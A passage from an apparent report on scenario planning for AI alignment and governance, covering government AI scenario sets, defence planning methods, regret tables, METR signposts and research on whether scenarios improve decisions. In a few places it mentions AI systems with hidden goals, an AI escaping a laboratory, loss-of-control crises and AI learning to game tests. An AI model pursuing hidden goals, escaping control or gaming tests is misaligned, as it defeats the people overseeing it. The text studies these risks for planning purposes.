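The official might also wrongly conclude from the two middle scenarios that keeping AI at the middle level would be enough to keep it safe. Security is high in both, at 5 with cooperation and 4 without, and it collapses only when progress takes off. But the stories for both assume that technical safety research goes well. If alignment is hard even for AI at that level, slowing down gives researchers time but doesn't solve the problem, and the set has no story in which this happens.

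The 2023 set seemed to offer a better comparison because two of its scenarios scored 5 for capability, but one scored 1 for safety and the other 4. The Government Office for Science merged them into Take-Off because they overlapped. It also lowered the second scenario's safety score to 1, since its story had always been about the risk of misalignment. The old set therefore separated capability from safety more in its scores than in its stories. The team could instead have rewritten the second story to match its score, which would have given the official a future with very capable and mostly safe AI.

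Two variants of Take-Off would fill most of the gap. In one, research accelerates as fast and the rivalry is as bitter as in the original, but current training methods produce systems that do what their developers intend (100). In the other, the system has the same hidden goal, but the US and Chinese governments would both accept a pause (111). The official could compare each with the original and see one change at a time.

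### Whether security and job losses are drivers

The set gives all six uncertainties the same standing, although some depend on others. Its annex explains how each affects the rest. For instance, job losses tend to increase as AI becomes more capable, more secure and more widely adopted, because employers will hand more work to systems they can trust. Labour displacement is therefore largely an outcome of the other uncertainties. As with Unum's scenarios, this rules it out as a driver for a labour ministry, but not for planners who can do little about unemployment, such as defence officials who have to recruit in whatever job market results.

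Security is even less suitable as a driver for alignment work. The heading covers whether systems pursue the intended goals, whether people can control them, whether anyone can understand their reasoning, and how much harm malicious users do. The first three are what alignment researchers are trying to achieve, so a laboratory can't use them as drivers, just as it can't use CFG's "scalable alignment". The set has no score for alignment difficulty, which is the underlying driver.

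The combined heading also hides why a scenario scores low. Open Frontier's low score comes mainly from misuse, and Take-Off's comes mainly from misalignment. Controls on dangerous models might reduce misuse but do little about misalignment.

The team did take care to leave new interventions by the British government out of the scenarios, so that departments can test such interventions against them. This rule has at least one apparent exception. In Augmented Growth, allies including the Five Eyes countries, of which Britain is one, agree on shared safety standards for the most capable AI. British diplomats testing whether to push for such standards would find them already in place.

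### The case for a general-purpose set

The Government Office for Science has an answer to most of this. It wrote the scenarios for every department, so an alignment funder is not the typical user. It says that the scenarios are not mutually exclusive, that the real future will combine elements of several, and that one may turn into another. It also asks departments to adapt the set to their own decisions.

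The Department of Health and Social Care assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it was asking how the health system should use such AI, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then redefined the remaining uncertainties for health. Adoption, for example, now included whether hospitals build up their own abilities or become locked into one supplier's platform. This was sensible, since the original adoption scores of 4, 5 and 4 barely distinguish the three scenarios.

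A shared set helps a department find out what it would have to cope with. Five vivid and very different futures may be enough to show an official whether a benefits system could handle a sudden rise in unemployment. But admitting that the scenarios overlap does not excuse confounding, which is a separate fault. The guidance also asks users to work out which features of each scenario would help or hinder a policy. They can't do this reliably when several features always change together, so a department with a question like the alignment official's needs extra scenarios.

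### When events overtake a driver's range

A well-balanced set can still fail if one end of a driver's range is no longer possible. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both have the lowest capability score, which describes AI in 2030 that helps with scientific discoveries but cannot "autonomously drive breakthroughs".

Four months after the set came out, AI made such a breakthrough by refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Many results in computer science relied on the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, from October 2026, describes how an internal model found the core of a faster method without human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the OpenAI proof.

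Another result followed in November, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge guided the approach until near the end, so this is weaker evidence of autonomy. In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

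The low score is still partly accurate. Computers can check answers in mathematics and algorithms, and the scenarios already allow AI to beat experts in some fields of this kind. AI might still be unable to lead a breakthrough in biology, handle long open-ended work reliably or keep learning after its release. But the lowest level lists software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation as fields where AI beats experts, and mathematics is added only at the middle level. In mathematics, AI in late 2026 already resembles the middle level for 2030.

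The first set aged in a similar way. Its lowest capability level limited AI to "call and response" under human oversight, but by 2026 the same office was describing agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little human help. Both sets therefore set their minimum capability too low. The 2026 set is especially likely to become outdated because it defines its scores relative to the present. A score of 1 is supposed to mean AI substantially more capable than in June 2026, so the definition needs revising as time passes.

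The pace has changed too. According to an annex, the length of task AI can complete is doubling about every seven months. In November 2026, METR, the evaluator behind that research, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

An outdated range can also make confounding worse. If a planner drops the two scenarios with the lowest capability, the three that remain are the ones the health department chose. Their security scores are 5, 4 and 1, and their capability scores are 3, 3 and 5. Unsafe AI would then appear only where AI is most capable, and the correlation between security and capability would go from −0.33 to −0.97.

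Redefining the low end would be better. It could include AI making breakthroughs on its own, but only where a computer can check the answer. The high end would add breakthroughs that experts have to judge. This version would suit alignment planners, since how much alignment research they can delegate to AI depends on the same distinction. It would also need a signpost, such as an AI system leading a discovery in a field with no automatic test.

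### What varying one driver at a time misses

Hua and Belfield tested European competition law against one variable at a time. Convergence Analysis lists their five variables: the most important input to AI progress (algorithms, computing power or data), the speed of development, the capability of AI, the number of leading developers, and the type of developers and their relationship. The first four have three values each. The last has six, because it combines whether the developers are companies or states with whether they compete or cooperate. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations.

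Considering the variables separately left only 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 values. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), an earlier version of the study from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, also included the technical design of AI systems. It found that competition law would remain a strong means of control in some scenarios and could become much weaker in others.

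Varying each driver separately can miss failures that need two conditions at once. Suppose regulators take three years to decide a case. If AI develops fast but many companies compete, no company has much power to abuse, so the delay does little harm. If one company dominates but AI develops slowly, the decision still arrives in time to matter. If one company dominates and AI develops fast, the market may have changed too much by then for the decision to help. An analyst who starts from slow development with many companies and varies each driver separately will find no problem, because they never examine fast development and a dominant company together.

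The same thing happens with the three alignment drivers. Starting from 000 and changing one answer at a time gives 000, 100, 010 and 001. This set also has four scenarios, but none has two yes answers, so it never combines fast research with hard alignment. Each comparison with 000 is very easy to interpret, though, because exactly one answer has changed. The approach works badly for a planner who doesn't know where to start, but well for one who is confident about the starting point and wants to know which single change would upset a plan, as with the two variants of Take-Off.

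Hua and Belfield could have assessed 18 scenarios instead of 18 separate values or all 486 combinations. Experimental design offers a set of 18 scenarios in which every value of each variable appears with every value of every other variable. No smaller set would do this, because pairing the six values of the last variable with the three of any other already takes 18 scenarios. Each scenario would have taken more work to assess than a single value. Eighteen scenarios are too many for a workshop but manageable for two researchers writing a paper.

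Pairs would still not be enough if the law failed only when three conditions held together, for instance when development is fast, one developer dominates, and that developer is a foreign state. A team that suspects this has to deliberately add a scenario that combines all three.

### Searching for every future that events can reach

The methods so far choose combinations first and leave the writer to explain how they come about. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, use a computer to search for the explanations as well. An analyst names the drivers and describes the current situation, the actors and their goals, the actions open to them, and what each action requires and changes. The program then searches for chains of events up to a fixed length and returns one chain for each combination of driver values it can reach.

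Each chain has to meet four conditions:

- **Plausible:** actors do only what serves their aims, answers an earlier move or prepares for something that does, and the events form one connected story.
- **Consistent:** the chain never produces two facts that the analyst has declared incompatible.
- **Relevant:** something the organisation cares about ends up different from how it started.
- **Challenging:** the drivers do not all end up as the organisation expects.

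No two scenarios in the set may end with the same driver values. The program does not rank scenarios by likelihood, so it does not favor familiar futures over strange ones.

The researchers illustrated the method by applying it to past events. For the first case, they described relations among China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States on 1 January 2021, using a database of news reports and tables of facts such as alliances and sanctions. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With up to five events per chain, the program returned eight scenarios. Across these, five pairs went to war at least once. Three of the five had fought by the start of 2026: Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–United States. The other two, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States, had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario.

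The starting description listed only seven pairs as tense or hostile, and all three wars came from those seven. Five pairs chosen at random from the seven would include all three wars about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% for five chosen from all the pairs, so the starting description explains much of the success. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened. The result shows that the method can produce sensible sets, but it is weak evidence that the method would have done so in 2021.

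The second case covered four shipping routes, with three drivers: whether the route was closed, whether shipping lines diverted, and whether a manufacturer had to stop production. Abdelwahed and colleagues found that each set contained three combinations of these drivers. One combination came true at each of Suez, Panama and Baltimore, and none did at the Strait of Hormuz. This count excludes the Suez blockage of March 2021, which they had used to calibrate the model.

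Some of the stories had the right outcome but the wrong cause. In reality, attacks on ships in the Red Sea diverted traffic from Suez, and drought restricted the Panama Canal. In the program's stories, a blockage caused both disruptions. A manufacturer that only wanted to know whether its parts would arrive late could still use these stories. But a manufacturer deciding whether to lobby for naval escorts or find a supplier on another route would be preparing for the wrong problem.

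The Suez set also missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and others halted production in Europe. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock. These six events already exceed the limit of five.

The limit also introduces confounding. Five events are too few to start both the Russia–Ukraine war and a second war, so the Russia–Ukraine war never coincides with another in the eight scenarios. In reality, it overlapped with both of the others. A trading company using the set could not have tested its plans against two of those wars at once. Allowing seven events adds a scenario in which Russia fights Ukraine while Iran fights the United States, but makes the search longer.

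The fourth condition also removes a useful comparison, because it excludes the future the organisation expects. In the Suez example, that is the future in which ships pass normally and factories keep running. Planners who want to measure the losses from a disruption should add it back to the set.

The main obstacle to varying the difficulty of alignment is that the program varies only what events can change. Governments can agree to a pause and companies can speed up research, but no action changes alignment's inherent difficulty. That difficulty is an unknown fact about the present, and the current version gives every such unknown a single value at the start. The researchers suggest that future versions could set this assumption separately for each scenario. Until then, a foundation would have to run the program twice, once assuming that alignment is easy and once assuming that it is hard.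 It could then check that none of the eight combinations is missing merely because its chain of events was too long, and choose its four scenarios from the combined results.

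## Testing plans against scenarios: methods from defence planning

A foundation that has chosen four scenarios still has to test how its plans would fare in each. Armed forces face the same problem whenever they order ships or aircraft that will serve for decades. Researchers working for them have developed several ways to find a plan's weak points before anyone pays for it.

Some defence studies describe the future without reference to any particular plan. The British Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* series, for example, covers forces such as population change, climate change and new technology over about the next 30 years. Such a study is a good source of drivers, but it doesn't show which trends would make a given plan fail. To find those, a planner can start with the plan and look for the conditions under which it fails. The planner can then leave out even a dramatic trend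 if the plan works with or without it.

The US Army first planned by projecting trends, as in its "Army 21" exercise, which considered how it might have to fight up to 30 years later. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) explains that this method tends to produce a believable future with a clear path from the present, but that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain. After the Soviet empire collapsed, even short-term plans had this problem. RAND proposed starting instead with the assumptions behind the Army's own plans, which the Army could know.

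### Assumption-based planning

The method has five steps. Suppose a laboratory plans to hand most of its alignment research to AI over the next two years.

1. List the plan's assumptions about the future, for instance that reviewers will recognise bad research and that competitors will leave the laboratory two years to finish.
2. Pick out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the laboratory would have to change the plan significantly without it. It is vulnerable if some plausible event could overturn it within the two years.
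3. Choose signposts, events or measurements that would show an assumption weakening.
4. Find shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the last two steps using the example of a dinner date. Someone with an unreliable car can take it to a garage (shaping) or arrange to borrow a neighbour's (hedging). Hedging is usually harder to think of, because the planner has to imagine that the assumption has already failed and plan again.

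| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers recognise bad research | Other teams can't reproduce results that reviewers approved | Train reviewers and give them more time | Keep enough human researchers to take the work back |
| Competitors leave two years | A rival releases a much stronger model | Seek an agreement on pace | Prepare a six-month version of the programme |

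The most dangerous assumptions in a plan are the unwritten ones. In late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the economic boom would continue. He was taken aback but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished. In 1987, the team found that a proposed military doctrine assumed the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. This finding led to changes that explicitly addressed the importance of keeping that lead. Both accounts come from the method's main developer, who acknowledges that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented.

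A broken assumption usually means that a driver has taken an unwelcome value. The assumption in the first row of the table, for example, depends on how much alignment research people can check. Scenarios built this way are relevant by design, but only to the plan they were built from, so a funder comparing three plans would have to combine three lists. Breaking one assumption at a time also varies only one driver at a time, which can miss the combined effect of several. The laboratory might survive either bad reviewing or a strong rival, but not both.

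### Capabilities-based planning

For nearly four decades from the 1960s, American defence planners chose what forces to buy using one or two detailed scenarios that fixed the enemy, the warning time and the course of the war. In the 1990s the scenarios were wars with Iraq and North Korea. Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation*, calls this a trick that worked while the Soviet Union was such a large and varied threat that preparing for it prepared the country for most other things.

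No single scenario can be the worst in every respect, although planners thought of these as worst cases. A very large enemy army takes a long time to assemble, which gives the defender more warning. A scenario for a war in an allied country may include bases that are already stocked. The National Academies' *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005) also blames the reliance on individual scenarios more than the use of threats.

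Davis defines capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges, within a budget that forces choices. He begins with a long list of "name-level" scenarios, such as "China attacks Taiwan", but considers the list useful mainly for broadening the imagination. The analyst then varies what lies behind each name:

- the political context, including allies and warning time
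- each side's objectives and strategy
- the size of the forces
- how well they fight
- terrain and weather
- other assumptions, such as how fast an army can move

One of his examples is stopping an invading army within 100 km, using only aircraft and missiles. The outcome depends on five variables. The defenders can succeed if they overcome the enemy's air defences within a day, the army advances at 35 km a day and stops after losing 1,000 armoured vehicles, and at least 100 aircraft or their equivalent are present from the start and each destroy four vehicles a day.

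Changing one value can undo this. If the air defences hold out for five days, the army will have advanced 175 km before the first attack. If the army moves at 70 km a day, the defenders will have less than half a day left to stop it after the first day. The army's nationality matters only if it changes one of these values.

"An AI system escapes from a laboratory" names a scenario but doesn't give enough detail to plan for it. Whether anyone can contain the system depends on how fast it copies itself, who owns the servers it reaches and how quickly someone with legal authority can have them switched off. Norway's planners likewise had to add details such as the enemy's speed to their classes of threat before they could work out how many ships and soldiers they needed.

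Davis also advises a defence secretary to concentrate on capabilities that will not be developed without the secretary's attention. The US Air Force will pursue control of the air whatever the secretary says, so urging it to wastes time. An alignment funder can likewise concentrate on work that developers would not do on their own. Developers have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, but much less reason to pay for a system that lets rivals inspect one another.

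### Finding the scenarios in which a plan fails

Davis chose his five variables after years of studying the problem. Robust decision making, another RAND method, uses a computer to help find which variables matter. According to RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, decision-makers first set out their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then model each option in a great many futures, look for what the failures have in common, and compare the options' advantages and drawbacks. The group improves the options and repeats the process until it settles on one. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2016) applied the method to choosing a mix of munitions.

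Scenario discovery is the search for what the failures have in common. EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for scenario discovery, follows an analysis by Benjamin Bryant and Lempert. It uses 882 runs of a model, 89 of which are "cases of interest". When an analyst is testing a plan, the cases of interest are the runs in which the plan fails.

The algorithm starts with a "box" that contains every run. It removes about a tenth of the runs, those with the highest or lowest values of one input, using a cut that raises the proportion of failures among the rest. It then repeats this with the smaller box. The first finished box contained 45 runs, all failures. This box is a scenario, defined by the range of values left for each input.

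Lempert (2020) lists three qualities for judging such a box:

- **Coverage** is the share of all failures that fall inside the box. Here it is 45 of 89, or 51%.
- **Density** is the share of runs inside the box that are failures. Here it is 100%, compared with 10% among all 882 runs.
- **Interpretability** is how easily people can understand the box. This one restricts six inputs, which is a lot to fit into one story.

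Improving one quality usually worsens another. A larger box would cover more of the remaining 44 failures but would probably include some successes, and a box with three conditions would be easier to explain but less exact. The software therefore offers many boxes, and the user chooses among them.

The US Bureau of Reclamation and seven states used scenario discovery in a 2012 study of the Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people. They combined different assumptions about river flow, water demand and dam operation into 23,508 futures, and simulated the river in each up to 2060. One goal was to keep Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet.

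Most of the danger to the states on the lower river arose when the river's average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average flow below 13 million. The planners named this scenario "Low Historical Supply" because such conditions had occurred before. They then tested plans that would start conservation or desalination projects whenever the reservoirs or the recent flow fell below set levels.

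A causal scenario set should come from this kind of process. The planners varied many inputs and kept the combination that made the existing plan fail, rather than choosing two axes because they seemed important.

This would be hard to repeat for alignment. The Colorado planners had a detailed model of a river system that engineers had managed for decades, and nobody has such a model of how AI systems acquire goals. An analyst could write several simple models that make different assumptions about this and look for failures that appear in all of them. But the algorithm can only restrict inputs that the analyst has varied. If every model assumes that safety tests give accurate results, no box will describe futures in which they don't.

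### A regret table for three plans

With only four scenarios, a foundation can do a similar search by hand. In the table below, the three digits again stand for fast research, hard alignment and a possible joint pause. The foundation chose these combinations so that no two drivers always change together. The payoffs are invented. Each cell gives a plan's payoff and, in brackets, its regret, which is how far the payoff falls short of the best in that column.

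| Plan | 000 | 011 | 101 | 110 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improve current methods | 90 (0) | 30 (50) | 85 (0) | 10 (30) | 50 |
| Prepare a pause | 70 (20) | 80 (0) | 70 (15) | 25 (15) | 20 |
| AI-assisted alignment research | 80 (10) | 50 (30) | 80 (5) | 40 (0) | 30 |

A foundation that wants to minimise its largest regret would prepare a pause, which is never more than 20 points worse than the best plan.

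The regrets also show which drivers make each plan fail. The plan to improve current methods fails when alignment is hard, but it is the best plan in both scenarios where alignment is easy. Its payoff is lowest in scenario 110, but its regret is highest in 011 because a much better plan is available there.

Preparing a pause is the best plan only in scenario 011, where alignment is hard and rivals would take part. In 000 and 101, alignment is easy and a pause is unnecessary. In 110, rivals refuse to take part. The plan therefore depends on two drivers, the difficulty of alignment and rivals' willingness to pause.

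AI-assisted research also has its largest regret in 011, but the table doesn't show why. The cause could be slow research, since less capable AI would be less help with a hard problem, or the possibility of a pause, since that gives the plan a strong competitor. The foundation could find out by adding 010, in which research is slow and alignment is hard but rivals would refuse a pause. If the regret disappears there, the possibility of a pause was the cause.

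Since the payoffs are guesses, the foundation should check whether changing one would change its choice. If AI-assisted research scored 65 in 011 instead of 50, its largest regret would fall from 30 to 15, and it would overtake preparing a pause. Any score above 60 would be enough to overtake it. Improving current methods would still come last if it gained the same 15 points in 011. The foundation should therefore spend its time finding out how much today's AI can contribute when alignment is hard. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Baig and colleagues help answer that question.

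The ranking also depends on the decision rule. AI-assisted research has the highest average payoff, at 62.5 compared with 61.25 for preparing a pause. It also has the best worst case, at 40 compared with 25. A foundation that considered the four scenarios equally likely, or that cared most about avoiding the lowest payoff, would choose AI-assisted research.

Another drawback of minimising the largest regret is that adding a plan nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone adds a plan to release products as fast as possible, which scores 110 in 000 and 0 in every other scenario. Its largest regret is 85, so it ranks last. But it raises the best score in 000, which increases the regret of preparing a pause there from 20 to 40 and that of AI-assisted research from 10 to 30. AI-assisted research then ranks first of the four plans. The foundation should include only plans it would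 seriously consider, and should compare the results under more than one rule.

### What governments would need in an AI crisis

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) reports a pilot that applies these defence methods to AI. Mengesha and colleagues wanted to know what a government must be able to do whichever crisis comes. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, such as COVID-19. The American government once derived a national list of capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the list leaned towards terrorism.

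To avoid a similar bias, the team fixed its variables in advance. It gave each of four classes of threat three yes-or-no variables, which make eight combinations per class.

| Threat class | Variables |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is AI in few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does someone intend the result? Does that person have legal authority? Does AI act without human approval? |
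| Biological threats | Intent, legal authority, how many people have access to the AI |
| Cyberattacks | Intent, how many people have access to the AI, whether it acts without approval |

The full design has 32 scenarios, although the paper reports 28 in one place and 29 in another. The team listed 65 capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use, and rated 13 of them. For each scenario, raters judged whether the government would need the capability, whether it could be improvised in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also scored how well it would work and how much harm it would do.

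The number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much within a class of scenarios as between classes. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, while one scenario about concentration of power, in which someone wins a race to artificial general intelligence, needed none.

If this result holds up, it supports organising scenarios by driver rather than by threat label. An official who prepared for one typical example of each class of threat would miss much of the variation in what governments need. Knowing that a crisis is a "cyberattack" would be less useful than knowing whether anyone intended it and whether the AI is acting without human approval.

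However, the pilot is too small to settle much. Each capability had at most two ratings, all from the research team. The team also made the scenarios within each class as different as possible, which would increase the variation within classes whatever its cause. The chosen variables may not have caused the variation, because the scenarios also differ in other details. To test whether they did, raters would have to compare scenarios that differ in one variable at a time.

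The gap between what a crisis demanded and what a government could improvise also varied by class: 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions already deal with disease outbreaks and hackers, so a class label can still be a useful guide to who is ready. One of the variables, whether the harm is tangible, is itself an outcome.

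Like the foundation, Mengesha and colleagues tried several decision rules. Two capabilities, getting institutions to act and working with other countries, ranked near the top under most of them, which suggests that a government could start with these before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Getting institutions to act met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off AI systems in use met it in 32%.

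The capabilities are mostly ways to respond once a crisis is developing, so the exercise can't show how far alignment research would reduce the chance of one. The authors also say their method does not specify when a government should pay for a capability it may never need.

### Signposts

Planners can use signposts to decide when to act. The Colorado plans used the levels of two reservoirs and the river's flow over the previous five years. Dewar and colleagues say a signpost should also be unambiguous and impossible to fake. The second requirement is hard to meet for AI systems because they can learn to game tests.

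Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers for abandoning the assumption that transformative AI is far away: an AI system that can complete a software project of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. METR already measures something close to the first with its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR reported in November 2026 that the horizon had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about May 2027.

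The time horizon tracks what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers. It is an early indication of how fast AI research will go, but it does not measure that driver, because research also needs judgement and computing power. It should prompt funders to reconsider any long project before renewing it. The horizon would grow about tenfold between annual grant reviews, so funders that review grants once a year should do so more often.

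METR came closer to measuring the driver itself in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). Using internal data, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers go faster.

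The foundation should recheck the regret table after this finding. If it decides that research is now fast and drops scenarios 000 and 011, the largest regret of AI-assisted research falls to 5, compared with 15 for preparing a pause, so the foundation would switch to AI-assisted research.

That would be premature, because alignment is hard in the two remaining scenarios only where a pause is impossible, so the effects of these two drivers can't be separated. The foundation first needs to add scenario 111, in which research is fast, alignment is hard and rivals would accept a pause. If preparing a pause scored 75 there and AI-assisted research scored 45, the largest regret of AI-assisted research would be 30 again, and preparing a pause would still be the better choice.

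Anthropic has its own signpost for the same driver. Its safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company has observed the acceleration or only expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

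Counting expectations makes sense when the response takes a long time. If Anthropic waited until a model had clearly sped up research, that model might already be helping to build the next one. Reaching the threshold should therefore prompt Anthropic to decide, before the next model exists, how much testing and security that model needs and how long to wait before using it for research. But expectations are harder to check than measurements and easier to adjust to suit the company. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report found that the report had understated the acceleration, which is a good reason to have an outside measurement as well.

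How early a signpost must appear depends on how long the response takes. A laboratory can lengthen its safety tests within days, so it can wait until it observes a change. A foundation that needs a year to assemble a team of inspectors has to act earlier. If it wants the team ready when the time horizon reaches 270 hours, it has to start when the horizon is about 27 hours, its current level.

All three signposts concern the speed of research, so the foundation still needs signposts for the other two drivers. To gauge alignment difficulty, a laboratory could choose a set of safety methods, apply them unchanged to each new model, and have an outside team look for failures that the methods missed. If the team found more failures with each generation, that would be evidence that alignment is hard. To gauge rivals' willingness to pause, the foundation could watch how rivals respond to small commitments.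 Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones. If a competitor adopted the same wait and let outsiders verify it, the foundation would have some reason to expect cooperation on a longer pause.

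## What the evidence says about which structures improve decisions

Researchers have collected little evidence on whether people make better decisions when the drivers in a scenario set are neither overlapping nor confounded. An analyst can find overlap and confounding by reasoning about the set, but needs evidence to tell whether avoiding them improves decisions.

*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) cites two works for the method's "proven advantages": a 2023 review of earlier reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette in *Futures*, which covers the types of scenario planning and their effectiveness, and a 1993 article by Paul Schoemaker, who is also one of the 2026 work's six authors. "Proven" is too strong, since the six also say that scenario quality varies widely and that the field has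 no standard objective criteria for judging it.

Other reviewers have been more cautious. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and concluded that there was too little research to give much guidance on designing scenarios that influence policy. Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, found too little evidence about the effects on either individuals or organisations. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, report that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works. It rarely shows which features of the process lead to which results, information that would help someone choose between a grid and a morphological table.

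Work on AI does not fill the gap. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 computing papers that use scenarios, 21 of them mainly about AI. It identified five purposes, including learning what users need, provoking ethical reflection and anticipating threats, but choosing between plans was not one of them. However, the review covered only one digital library, so it missed most writing on AI governance.

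Evidence is scarce partly because every practitioner works differently and companies rarely publish their strategy methods, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). The outcome of a decision also depends on much besides how people made it. A 2001 study found that firms using scenario planning grew faster and earned more, but this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on planning. Researchers have therefore mostly measured changes in judgement.

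### Confidence and framing

People tend to be too sure of their forecasts, so early experiments tested whether scenarios make them less sure. Schoemaker asked MBA students to forecast quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as a company's profit margin, and to put a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. But in a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group in their long-range forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago.

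Phadnis and colleagues suggest two explanations: only the second experiment had a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting. Neither result shows that the students forecast better, since a wider range is an improvement only if the first range was too narrow.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) examines a different error, framing bias, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision. For example, a manager may accept a project with an 80% chance of success but reject the same project when told it has a 20% chance of failure. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just finished a demanding exercise may well think they decided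 carefully.

### Experts judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops in which American transport experts advised public agencies on what to build over the next 30 years. The participants included company heads, transport executives and government planners, and they knew the agencies would use their advice. The team had written four scenarios with the two-axis method and randomly assigned each expert to one of them, within groups based on employer type.

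Before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against every investment and said how confident they were. Experts assigned to the same scenario then spent the morning together, discussing what it implied and voting on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. They then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the votes and answered the questions a third time.

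At an ocean port, 198 of 285 judgements (69%) had changed by the end of the day, but average confidence barely changed, from 0.811 to 0.814. At a state transport department, 55% of judgements changed and the overall spread of confidence did not change significantly. Scenarios made some experts surer and others less sure. There was no control group, so nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the experts had just filled in the form twice.

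The morning's results are more informative. At the port, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable when the group had found the investment useful in its scenario, compared with 47% of changed judgements overall. When the group had found the investment wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Part of this is circular, because the experts had helped to cast the votes. But the questionnaire asked about the next 30 years in general, and the experts had drawn their scenarios by lot, so spending a few hours on one scenario seems to have changed their advice about the actual future. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

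The third workshop measured whether experts wanted flexible strategies. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, ranging from building specific projects to setting money aside for that type. The share of choices for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the two most flexible rose from 20% to 34%. The statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent although they came from only 27 people, so it overstates how certain the result is.

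More flexibility isn't always better. A foundation that waits to commit its money until it knows how hard alignment is may leave too little time for a six-year research project. To tell whether scenarios improve decisions, researchers need a task with a right answer.

In *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), participants played several rounds of a business game that they could win only by abandoning a strategy that had worked earlier. Those who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, so it may also help less at a laboratory whose training methods have succeeded so far.

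This is the best evidence that scenarios can improve a choice. However, the game always rewarded switching, so it can't show whether the same exercise would lead people to abandon a strategy that still works.

### Whether the structure makes a difference

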